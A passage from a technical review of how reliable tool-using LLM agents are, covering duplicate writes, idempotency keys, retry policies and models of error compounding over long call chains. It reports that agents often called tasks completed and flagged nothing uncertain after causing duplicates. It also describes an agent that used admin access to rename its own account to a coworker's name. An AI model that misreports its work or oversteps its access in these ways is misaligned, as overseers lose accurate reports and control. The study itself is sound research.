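| Harness waits 15 minutes | not tested | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Harness waits 1 hour | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
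| Agent decides, all writes accept keys | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Waiting works very well if the longest possible delay is short and known. With the fixed delay, a two-minute wait even did better than keys, because agents didn't always use keys correctly. With the varying delay, an hour's wait was too short for 18% of the delays tested. A wait of a little over two hours would have covered all of them, but only because Li capped the delays at two hours. The 67% success rate for a five-minute wait somewhat overstates how well the policy works, since only half of the delays were that short. The other successes came from agents that never tried to repeat the write.

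For the shop, a long wait may be quite acceptable for a refund, which customers don't expect within seconds, but would be much less acceptable for an urgent alert to an engineer.

### Offering a key on every write

The clearest evidence for keys comes from a version of Li's sandbox in which every write that is unsafe to repeat accepts a key. The only other change was that the tool descriptions explained the new argument. Across the four models and all the faults in this test, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. They fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice.

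The agents attached keys in 98% of runs without help from the harness. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents used the keys incorrectly. In the runs with late requests, agents repeated a write with its original key 432 times, and none of these repeats caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate, since a key on the second attempt can't protect the first. In two other cases an agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates.

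With a harness component that attached keys automatically, 99% of runs succeeded without a duplicate. How much a shop would gain depends on how many of its tools already accept keys. Li suggests that many real APIs may accept them for a smaller share of writes than the two out of eleven here, but gives no count. Payment services probably accept them more often. Jena and colleagues' draft lists more than a dozen implementations, most of them payment or banking services such as Stripe, Adyen, PayPal and Square, though they use different names for the key. The email sent after a refund may well have no such protection against duplicates.

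### Retries that the model never sees

Many programs that call web services automatically repeat failed requests. Li tested a harness that did this up to three times after a timeout, server error or rate limit, waiting longer each time and not telling the model. The share of runs that finished without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. The models had been handling lost replies well by checking whether the write had succeeded before repeating it, but the harness repeated the write before they could check.

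Automatic retries did no harm when the harness limited them to rate-limit errors and HTTP status 503 (service temporarily unavailable). In LIMBO, a service never carries out a request when it returns either error. A developer would need to confirm that the same holds for the real service.

A retry with a fixed key is also safe. Stripe's software kits can generate a key and use it for every automatic attempt, but that key belongs to a single call to the kit. If an agent calls the tool again after a timeout, the kit may generate a new key, and Stripe would then treat the second call as a new payment. Stripe tells programmers who retry across separate calls to store the key and supply it each time.

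Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, measured the harm from blind retries on two simulated office tasks, using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. When 35% of calls timed out after the service had received them, the highest fault rate they tested, the agent repeated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. A harness that checked before retrying lowered both figures to 20%. But they had instructed the comparison agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so these results don't show how the model would behave without those instructions. In a separate run with three versions of the harness, checking without retrying did at least as well as checking and then retrying.

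Li's results suggest that the same harness would do little for a stronger model. When Li added a check before each repeated write, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77% and GPT-6 Sol went from 79% to 78%. In a more elaborate version, Li told the model that the harness would verify any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator for help less often after late requests (3% of runs, down from 12%), and its duplicate rate for those requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness's check was no better than the model's own at detecting a request in progress.

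Apart from hidden retries, the choice of harness made little difference. Li ran some of the tests in GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and another agent program, Hermes. Their duplicate rates were 27% to 30%, compared with 26% for a minimal harness.

### What agents reported afterwards

In the main LIMBO experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain, although the reporting tool has a field for uncertain actions.

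Some of these agents had no sign of a problem, because the network delivered their request twice and they saw only a success message. But an agent whose request timed out knew that the outcome had been in doubt at some point and could have said so. The duplicate often didn't exist yet when the agent wrote its report, as with the LinkedIn post, so one more check at the end of the task wouldn't necessarily have found it.

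The agents were no more careful with actions they couldn't undo. They repeated emails and comments without checking in 9.6% of runs, and repeated reversible writes without checking in 6.3%, a difference that may be due to chance.

### When an agent picks the wrong key

LIMBO's agents seldom changed a key between attempts, but their input contained no other keys that they might confuse with it. RetryBench, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, tests the case where such keys are present, using four software tasks, such as creating an issue or a release. The model is told that a call has timed out and that a lookup found nothing but may be out of date. It is also given the original key and told that repeating the call with this key is safe. The model then chooses once whether to retry with a key, retry without one, wait, stop, or leave the matter unresolved.

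In some versions, the prompt also contained a second key that offered no protection. The behavior of GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker of the two GPT-5.6 models in Huang's documentation experiments, depended strongly on how the prompt described this key.

| Description of the second key | Reused the valid key | Used the wrong key | Left it unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
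| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

The rules and the valid key were the same every time. When the second key's name suggested a use for it, Luna tried it in about a quarter of cases. The note that the second key was not a recommendation kept Luna from using it, but also made Luna less likely to use the valid key. The effect was similar with other wordings. Luna reused the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions when the prompt used three similar phrases about a recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when it used three neutral phrases.

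GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose the valid key every time, so this weakness may be confined to less capable models. Liu and colleagues also ran all three models with reasoning turned off. They describe the second key as a stress test and don't estimate how often such a key would appear in practice, though a log of earlier refunds could plausibly contain one.

A test with a single decision can also misrepresent how an agent behaves over many steps. In a related test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions, which produces no duplicates. In LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, it duplicated 65% of the late requests. The tasks and settings differ, but an agent that doesn't repeat a write at one step can still repeat it a few steps later.

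Li suggests having the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any key the model supplies on a retry. The harness then needs a way to identify which calls belong to the same action. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its arguments and the approximate time. If a customer returns two identical kettles from one order, two legitimate $40 refunds could get the same key, and the service would pay only one. Conversely, the same refund would get two keys if the model reworded the reason field on a retry, a change that also defeats MCP's `idempotentHint`. An identifier for each returned item would avoid both mistakes, as long as the shop's system creates it before the agent makes its first call.

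## Mathematical models of errors along a chain of calls

An agent may need eight calls to refund a kettle: four to look up the customer, order, payment and price, and one each to issue the refund, check that it went through, update the order and email the customer. A mistake in any of them can spoil the result. Mathematical models relate the reliability of the whole task to that of each call, and their forecasts vary widely with their assumptions about errors.

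### The product rule

Suppose a task needs $n$ calls and fails if any of them fails. If each call succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

If each call succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.97$, an 8-call task succeeds with probability 0.78 and a 30-call task with probability 0.40. The probability drops below one half at 23 calls. To complete 90% of 30-call tasks, an agent must fail on no more than about one call in 285.

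The rule comes from reliability engineering, where it describes a series system, a machine that works only if every part works. Høyland and Rausand (1994) recount in *A brief history of reliability* that the first ten V-1 missiles, which Germany developed during the Second World War, all failed despite high-quality parts. The mathematician Robert Lusser then derived the rule as a consultant. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces the idea to Eric Pieruschka, although some engineers call it Lusser's law.

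In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) argued that if each token a language model generates has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. He concluded that such models were "doomed" without a major redesign. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) points out that the algebra is correct, and that the open question is whether real errors are independent and impossible to recover from.

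*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens, while the rest are nearly certain to be correct. The same may hold for tool calls. If a task has 3 risky calls that each succeed 90% of the time and 27 routine ones that each succeed 99.9% of the time, the whole task succeeds 71% of the time. Adding 30 more routine calls lowers this only to 69%. The number of risky calls may therefore matter more than the total number of calls.

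The rule is now a common explanation for why agents fail. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show that 99% accuracy per step gives only 36.6% over 100 steps. *Less Is More* (2026) applies it to a Qwen 72B agent that took 4.8 steps on average and got 25.0% of its results right. The paper notes that even 90% accuracy per step would give roughly 59% overall, but also that it did not experimentally isolate compounding errors as the cause. An accuracy of about 75% per step would produce the actual 25.0%, but a single success rate can't test the rule, because some per-step accuracy $p$ will always reproduce it.

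### When the agent can repair its errors

A missile part that breaks in flight stays broken, but an agent may notice that a call has failed and put it right. Suppose it detects a failure with probability $d$ and then repairs it with probability $r$. The failure remains with probability $1 - dr$, so the chance that a call leaves an unrepaired failure is

$$(1-p)(1-dr)$$

With $p = 0.97$, $d = 0.8$ and $r = 0.9$, the probability of failure per call is $0.03 \times 0.28 = 0.0084$. The probability that the whole chain succeeds rises from 0.78 to 0.93 for 8 calls and from 0.40 to 0.78 for 30. It still declines exponentially with the number of calls, but about 3.6 times more slowly.

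An agent can't repair a failure it doesn't notice. Kraishan's fault-injection experiment found detection rates of 91.3% for explicit errors and 58.8% for plausible wrong values. With these rates as $d$, and $r = 0.9$ in both cases, a 30-call task would succeed 85% of the time if every failure were explicit and 65% if every failure were silent. The real gap could be larger, since an error message may also help the agent with the repair.

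The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose an agent raised them on 26.8% of successful calls, the rate in Kraishan's experiment, and each unnecessary repair had a 2% chance of breaking something, for instance by issuing a second refund. The failure rate per call would rise from 0.0084 to 0.0136, and success over 30 calls would fall from 78% to 66%.

It also assumes that the agent repairs a failure at once or never. A proposition in *Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of how language models handle problems with many steps, allows for later recovery. Let each step turn a correct state into a wrong one with probability $\epsilon$, and a wrong state into a correct one with probability at most $c$. The chance $s_n$ of being in a correct state after $n$ steps then satisfies

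$$s_n \le (1-\epsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

In the long run, success cannot exceed $c/(c+\epsilon)$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.03 and $c$ is 0.1, success is 0.85 after 8 steps and 0.77 after 30, then stays almost level. *Faith and Fate* treats recovery as a matter of luck, but an agent that rereads its records might have a much higher $c$. $c$ is zero for errors that can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong customer.

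If $d$ or $r$ is zero, the formula reduces to the product rule, which already describes a constant error rate. The chance of an error-free run falls faster than this only if later calls are less reliable than earlier ones. The faster decline doesn't follow from agents rarely recovering, as *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) suggests it does.

Good estimates of $d$ and $r$ are scarce. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error. These results suggest that detection often fails and that flagging a problem is not enough to correct it. They can't be used to estimate $d$ and $r$, however, because the sample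 excluded runs in which an agent repaired its mistake and succeeded.

### One misunderstanding behind every failure

The product rule assumes that calls fail independently. Suppose instead that the only risk is that the agent misreads one tool description, with probability 0.03, and that this misreading makes every call fail. The task then succeeds with probability 0.97, however many calls it requires.

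Suppose a shop's agent issues 30 refunds per run, and each refund has a 3% chance of being wrong. The average is 0.9 wrong refunds per run, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, 60% of runs contain at least one wrong refund. If they all come from confusing dollars with cents, 97% of runs have no errors and in the other 3% every refund is wrong. Testing one refund at a time would give a 97% success rate in both cases.

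Retrying doesn't help an agent that still misunderstands the tool's description. Reading the record back may not help either, since an agent that sees "amount: 40" will take it as confirmation that the customer got $40, even if the unit isn't dollars. A vote among several models also fails if they all misread the description. Patel and colleagues calculate that a vote among five agents cuts a 5% error rate to 0.11%, but this assumes their errors are independent.

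Differences between tasks have the same effect, but milder. If half of all tasks have a $p$ of 0.99 and the other half 0.95, the average is still 0.97, but the agent completes 48% of 30-call tasks instead of 40%. More generally, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when errors tend to occur together, the chance of none is at least as high as the product rule predicts. This may partly explain why *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found 74% success on chains of 20 subtasks where the rule predicted 41%, although its grading also skipped some intermediate steps.

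### When one error leads to others

An error in one call can make later calls less reliable. If an agent refunding a customer for a kettle misreads the price as $400, it may refund too much, record the wrong amount and email the customer the wrong figure.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for this. If a step fails with probability $q$ when everything before it is correct, and $c$ measures how strongly earlier errors affect later steps (a different $c$ from the recovery rate above), the failure probability at step $t$ is about

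$$q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With $q = 0.03$ and $c = 0.05$, the thirtieth step would fail about 12% of the time. The paper presents the formula as an aid to intuition and doesn't fit either number to data.

If an error makes later calls less reliable, the expected number of wrong calls rises, but the chance of a flawless run stays the same because the first error has already ruled one out. Suppose the probability $p$ that a call is correct falls from 0.97 to 0.80 after the first error. The chance of 30 correct calls remains 40%, but the expected number of wrong calls rises from 0.9 to 2.6. If the task can succeed with one wrong call but not two, its chance of success falls from 77% to 47%.

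*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) states that such cascades can push the chance of a fully correct output below $p^n$. This can happen only if some call is less likely than $p$ to succeed even when all earlier calls have succeeded, for instance because the agent's input has grown longer.

Carried-over errors may also make retries less useful. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) presents a model in which a failed attempt stays in the agent's input and raises the error rate of every later attempt. Yang applies the model to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of software tasks in one attempt and 81.2% in up to three. If attempts were independent, the second figure would be 98.6%. Assuming eight steps per attempt, Yang calculates that the error rate per step rises from 3.4% to 23.9% after a failure.

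Yang's model matches the Verdent result almost exactly, but only because Yang used that result to choose the higher error rate. Differences in task difficulty could explain the gap equally well. Another agent in the paper, USEagent, solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in up to five, compared with the 86.7% expected if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Each attempt started afresh, so earlier failures could not have contaminated later attempts.

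### The martingale analysis of MCP agents

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, concluded in February that errors in MCP agents build up linearly, which they take to rule out exponential failure. They give each response a distortion score $\Delta_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta_t = (1-\lambda)\,d_{\text{set}} + \lambda\,d_{\text{emb}}$$

Here $d_{\text{set}}$ measures how far the facts in the response differ from the correct set, and $d_{\text{emb}}$ measures the difference in meaning, using numerical representations of the texts. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. The total distortion $D(T)$ is the sum of the scores over $T$ calls.

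Since no response can add more than 1, the total can never exceed $T$. Growth is therefore at most linear by definition, however badly the agent performs. The actual theorem concerns how far the total can rise above its average:

1. Let $Z_t$ be the best forecast of the final total after $t$ responses. These forecasts form a martingale, a sequence in which the next value is on average equal to the current one.
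2. Assume that the effect of one response on later distortion shrinks by a factor $\beta$ with each further call. For a simple chain of calls, the effects from the second later call onwards then add up to at most $\alpha/(1-\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is at most 1.
3. A single response can therefore move the forecast by no more than $k = 1 + \alpha/(1-\beta)$.
4. Azuma's inequality, a standard result about martingales with limited steps, then gives the following bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\eta$:

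$$D(T) \le E[D(T)] + k\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\eta)}$$

The margin above the average grows with the square root of the number of calls, but it is very wide for short tasks. With $\beta = 0.7$, the main value in the experiments, and $\alpha = 1$, the 95% margin for ten calls is 33.5, although the total can't exceed 10. At an average distortion of 0.5 per call, the theorem's limit would fall below the maximum possible total only beyond 450 calls. Fan and colleagues calculated a tighter limit for their experiments. After ten calls, Qwen2-7B's average total was 5.26, below the limit of 9.15.

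The second step assumes that errors fade, which is the main point in dispute. An agent that misreads a price and never looks it up again may not satisfy this assumption. The experiments don't test it well, because the researchers set how strongly each query depended on earlier ones. The models were also small (7 to 8 billion parameters), and the tools always returned the same answer to the same query, so the results don't cover unpredictable tools.

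The score is a poor measure of whether an agent has done its job. With $\lambda = 0$, which counts only factual mismatches, Mistral-7B reached 27.06 out of a possible 30 after 30 calls. The total grew linearly, but the responses hardly matched the reference facts. With $\lambda = 1$, the total was 5.07, which Fan and colleagues describe as an 80% reduction in distortion, but much of it comes from changing what the score measures. In another test with Mistral, increasing the level of corruption in tool outputs from 0 to 0.2 raised the total only from 15.89 to 15.96. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the score misses the errors that matter most here.

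Even if distortion were scored perfectly, its linear growth would not contradict the product rule. Suppose each call fails independently with probability 0.03, and each failure adds 1 to the total distortion. After $n$ calls, the average distortion is $0.03n$, which grows linearly, while the chance of a fully correct run is $0.97^n$, which falls exponentially. A run of 30 calls has 0.9 errors on average and a 40% chance of having none. The chance of an error-free run is the relevant measure for a shop that needs every step of a refund to be right.

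### Which observations would tell the models apart

The table shows the chance of success under the assumptions used above.

| Model | 8 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule, $p = 0.97$ | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Half the tasks at 0.99, half at 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Immediate repair, $d = 0.8$, $r = 0.9$ | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Recovery at any later step, $c = 0.1$ | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
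| One shared misreading | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Immediate repair and later recovery give almost the same result at 30 calls but differ widely at 100, so a test needs chains of several lengths. Even then, the success curve alone may not distinguish them, as in a debate about data from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities and defines a task's length as the time it takes a human. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failing in each further minute of the task. This is the product rule in continuous form. It predicts that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that it is between a sixth and a quarter.

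Ord later concluded that the hazard rate probably declines as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this can't be inferred from the curve. For the type of curve that METR fits, whenever the 80% length is at most a quarter of the 50% length, the same curve could arise from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, with the rate differing from task to task. In the second row of the table, for example, average success declines more slowly at greater lengths even though $p$ never changes within a task.

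Repeating each task helps to detect such differences. If some tasks are much harder than others, or if an ambiguous description misleads the agent every time, a task's runs will tend to all succeed or all fail. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. A misreading that occurs only in occasional runs would instead produce many failed calls in a few runs and none in the others.

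Researchers can also compare how often an agent gets the same opening steps right in a short task and in a long one. Zhao did this with chains of simple arithmetic that Qwen3-8B worked out without tools. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Later experiments suggested that the longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the largest cause of the drop. Here the longer task lowered $p$, which neither the product rule nor the repair formula allows for.

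Researchers could use logs of individual calls to check whether errors become more frequent after the first one. Such an increase could come from carried-over error, a hard task, or a misread tool description. To separate these causes, researchers can insert a wrong value into some runs at random and compare the later calls, much as *More Vulnerable than You Think* did with faulty calls. If carried-over error is the only cause, the inserted value should make later calls worse. If the cause is a misread description, rewriting the description should remove the whole cluster of failures.

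To estimate $d$ and $r$, researchers need logs of both successful and failed runs that record each failure, whether the agent noticed it, and whether the repair worked. For silent failures, they also need the correct result from another source, because the agent's log will show a normal call.

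## Experiments on long chains of tool calls

If an agent completes 42% of tasks that need three calls, and every call is equally likely to fail, the product rule predicts that it will complete about 24% of tasks that need five. Researchers can check this prediction, but a lower score on longer tasks is weak evidence for the rule, because tasks with more calls usually differ in other ways too.

### More tools in ToolBench-X

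Tian and colleagues broke down their June 2026 results on faulty tools by the number of tools in each task. The table shows six of the twelve models and the mean of all twelve.

| Model | Three or fewer tools (104 tasks) | Four tools (829 tasks) | Five or more tools (173 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.490 | 0.428 | 0.335 |
| GPT-4o | 0.423 | 0.363 | 0.301 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.577 | 0.515 | 0.462 |
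| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.442 | 0.414 | 0.376 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.442 | 0.461 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.413 | 0.432 | 0.399 |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

All twelve models scored lower with five or more tools than with three or fewer, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score hardly changed. The mean score fell by 8 points, while the product rule predicts a fall of about 18.

Three quarters of the tasks use exactly four tools, so the comparison depends on two small groups. For a single model, a difference of up to about 12 points between those groups could be due to chance, and only GLM-5.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash had larger differences. The models also attempted the same tasks, so all of them would score lower on the 173 longer tasks if those happened to be harder. The limit of ten rounds per task may also lower scores on longer tasks, because an agent that calls each tool once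 has seven rounds left for recovery on a three-tool task but only five on a five-tool task.

The benchmark also distinguishes sequential tasks, in which a call needs the result of an earlier one, from parallel tasks, in which the calls don't depend on each other. Mean success was 0.37 on sequential tasks and 0.42 on parallel ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash had the largest gap, scoring 0.339 on sequential tasks and 0.528 on parallel ones, but GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.6 did better on the sequential tasks. Tian and colleagues take the difference in means as confirmation that errors accumulate when calls depend on earlier outputs. The two groups contain different tasks, though, so the difference could have other causes. A cleaner test would be to give the agent the correct result of each earlier call and check whether the difference disappears.

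### Calls rejected at random

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to vary task length and difficulty separately in *AgentCE-Bench*. The agent fills the empty slots in a plan, such as a 35-slot course timetable, choosing from 25 options for each. The researchers make a task longer by leaving more slots empty, from 1 to 21. They make it harder by adding decoys, which are options that satisfy the rules for their own slot but break a rule for the whole plan, such as a limit on the total price.

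In a test published in April, the program rejected each tool call with a probability of 10% or 30%. Scores fell at both rates, especially on tasks with many empty slots and decoys. The test covered only one model, Qwen3.5-122B, and one subject, with one task for each combination of length and difficulty. The results appear only as heatmaps, so they indicate that rejected calls lower scores but don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

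The results do show that the agent recovered from most rejections. Without faults, this model averaged 156 steps per task across the benchmark. At a 10% rejection rate, a run of that length would contain about 16 rejected calls. If every rejection were fatal, fewer than one run in ten million would succeed. But the agent still completed enough tasks at 10% that its scores fell further when the rate rose to 30%. A rejected call is an easy fault to handle, because the agent sees an explicit error and can repeat the call without side effects.

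This benchmark doesn't fully separate length from difficulty either. The limits on the whole plan apply to all the empty slots together, so filling one slot narrows the options for the others. A timetable with 21 empty slots is therefore a harder puzzle than one with five, even without decoys.

### A running sum with nothing to plan

An agent can fail a long task because of a bad plan or because of mistakes in carrying out a good one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests execution on a task that requires no planning. Each model received a dictionary that maps common words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model got one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

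The main experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, still made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to make mistakes in half of its runs.

The researchers also scored each turn on its own by checking whether the model had added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with an error-free history, so a longer input lowers accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. Sinha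 and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it.

With self-conditioning, an agent working through a list of refunds would be more likely to get the next one wrong after a mistake, even if the two customers' cases are unrelated. This effect starts only after the first error, so it can't explain why most runs went wrong within 15 turns.

This experiment involved no tool calls. The dictionary was part of the prompt, and a wrong total changed nothing outside the conversation.

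### Errors in the history of newer agents

Reasoning models did not show self-conditioning in the same study and could carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones can probably go further.

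In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) found only a partial correlation between how far a model gets before its first error and how well it recovers afterwards. GPT-5 was best at both, but some smaller models recovered well even though they did not get as far.

When an agent uses real tools, an error may affect both the agent's history and the outside world. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that experiments with invented histories can't separate these effects because they have no outside world. It finds that removing an error from the history hurts when the error's effects remain in the world. For example, if the shop's agent refunds $400 for a $40 kettle and the harness deletes that call from the history, the agent no longer knows it has $360 to recover. *Feedback That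 Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail, adds that clearing the history also discards the diagnosis.

A past error can even help an agent that recovered from it. *When to Intervene?* (October 2026) found that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Part of this difference may arise because some types of error are consistently easier to fix. Hand-written histories may also be imperfect substitutes for real ones. *Experience Rot* (November 2026), a study of how agents' past experience with a tool affects them, found that hand-written histories changed the size of the effect it measured.

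### Where errors enter a run

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks of increasing length involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened a task by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs on their benchmark, HORIZON, using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. As tasks grew longer, the success rate fell slowly at first and then sharply. The sharp drop came earlier for web and robot tasks than for operating system and database tasks.

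A sharp drop in success doesn't prove that errors in one part of a task damage the next. If an agent completes each part 60% of the time, joining four independent parts lowers success to 13%. The inserted steps can also be difficult in themselves. In the database tasks, each extension may add two or three filtering operations, all of which the agent has to get right. To show that length does additional harm, researchers would need to compare the score on the joined task with the product of the scores on its parts. APIFlow-Bench, discussed in the previous section, made a comparison of this kind, and its agents did better than the product predicted.

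A language model then sorted HORIZON's failed runs into seven categories. Faulty plans, limited memory and forgotten instructions accounted for a substantial share of the failures. The running-sum experiment ruled out faulty plans by supplying the plan, so its results cover only some of the ways a long task can fail. The categories are somewhat subjective. On a sample of 40 runs, two human experts agreed less with each other (0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than one of them did with the model (0.84).

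*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the November study of 95 failed runs described in the previous section, traced each failure to the earliest error that led to it. Wang and colleagues found that this error typically came 18% of the way through the run. In the runs with numbered steps, the failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, or two thirds of the run's length. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the wrong belief or value and used it again. Choosing the earliest error lowers the 18% figure, but human annotators had also marked a decisive step in 88 of the runs. The traced error came before that step in 37 runs, at the same step in 40 and after it in 11.

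Failures seldom began with an unreliable tool. Forty began with a wrong decision despite adequate information, 25 with a fabrication, seven at the interface to a tool, and one in an outside system. The line between fabrications and tool failures is not always clear, because some fabrications involved a tool that failed silently. For example, one agent passed the placeholder `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` as an argument and the tool reported success. The tasks were mostly research questions and programming, and almost no run changed anything outside the sandbox. An agent that depends on an unreliable payment service may well have a different mix of failures.

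When the first error occurs depends on the task. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On two sets of research questions, HotpotQA and GAIA, the first error often came in the first step, frequently because of a malformed tool call. In τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, it tended to come later, often when the agent broke a company rule or misread a new request from the customer. Even in successful τ²-Bench runs, 8.0% of the steps were wrong, which contradicts the product rule's assumption that any wrong step makes the run fail.

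These labels can't show whether one error makes the next more likely, because under the annotation rules every step that depended on an earlier mistake counted as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake.

### How one wrong value spreads

In one example from HORIZON, an agent builds an intermediate database table but omits the filter `is_deleted = false`, so the table includes deleted records. Every later analysis reads from this table and returns an inflated figure. The later queries may all be correct, and none returns an error.

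Wang and colleagues describe in more detail a stranger case from a simulated software company. The agent has to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server.

1. The agent is logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opens the user administration page and renames its own account "Alex Turner". The company's records now contain a wrong value.
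2. It sends its question to a different colleague but addresses the message to Alex.
3. It concludes that Alex has received the question and waits for an answer.
4. It reports for the remaining 81 turns that it is still waiting. The run ends after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

The agent took 98 actions, but their only effects outside the agent were the new account name and the misdirected message. Two results contained evidence of the mistake, and the agent used neither. Returning the agent to its state before the mistake would not have fixed the account name, which was stored in the company's system. The mistake also made the run longer, because the agent spent most of it waiting for a reply that could not come.

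### An exact calculation over 196 calls

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) provides the best evidence that an agent can complete a long chain of tool calls. Pai and Xian had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, compute MD5 step by step. MD5 turns a text into a short code, called a digest, and a single wrong number in the computation almost certainly makes the digest wrong. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order and carry four large numbers from each round to the next, through 64 rounds and 196 calls.

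With one provider of the model, 34 of 105 sessions produced a digest, and 21 of those digests were correct. That is 62% of the completed sessions but only 20% of all sessions, although some of the unfinished ones were development runs that the researchers stopped. With another provider of the same model, 2 of 73 sessions produced a digest, and both digests were wrong.

This result is compatible with the product rule. If errors were independent, a success rate of 62% over 196 calls would mean about one error in 400 calls, and 20% would mean about one in 120. The chain succeeded because errors were rare, but those that occurred still spread. The most common new error came when the model rearranged the four numbers after a round. The next tool received a wrong number and processed it correctly, and the model passed the wrong result to the following call. Pai and Xian confirmed that errors spread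 this way by putting only the first mistake of a failed run into the real algorithm and calculating the resulting digest.

The errors were not all random, however. Seven of the long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and no successful run did.

Several features of the task kept the error rate low. The model did not have to plan, because short, fixed instructions gave the order of the calls and every round repeated the same three calls. The tools never failed, changed or returned an ambiguous result. The model had to carry only a few numbers from one round to the next, and it had just seen them. It could also repeat a lookup without harm, since no call had a side effect.

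The model also needed access to its earlier reasoning. When the harness removed that reasoning between turns, runs failed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same text into the model's visible messages didn't help, which suggests that the model relies on its reasoning appearing in the same place as it did during training. Providers differ in whether they preserve the reasoning, so the same model can be reliable with one and fail with another.

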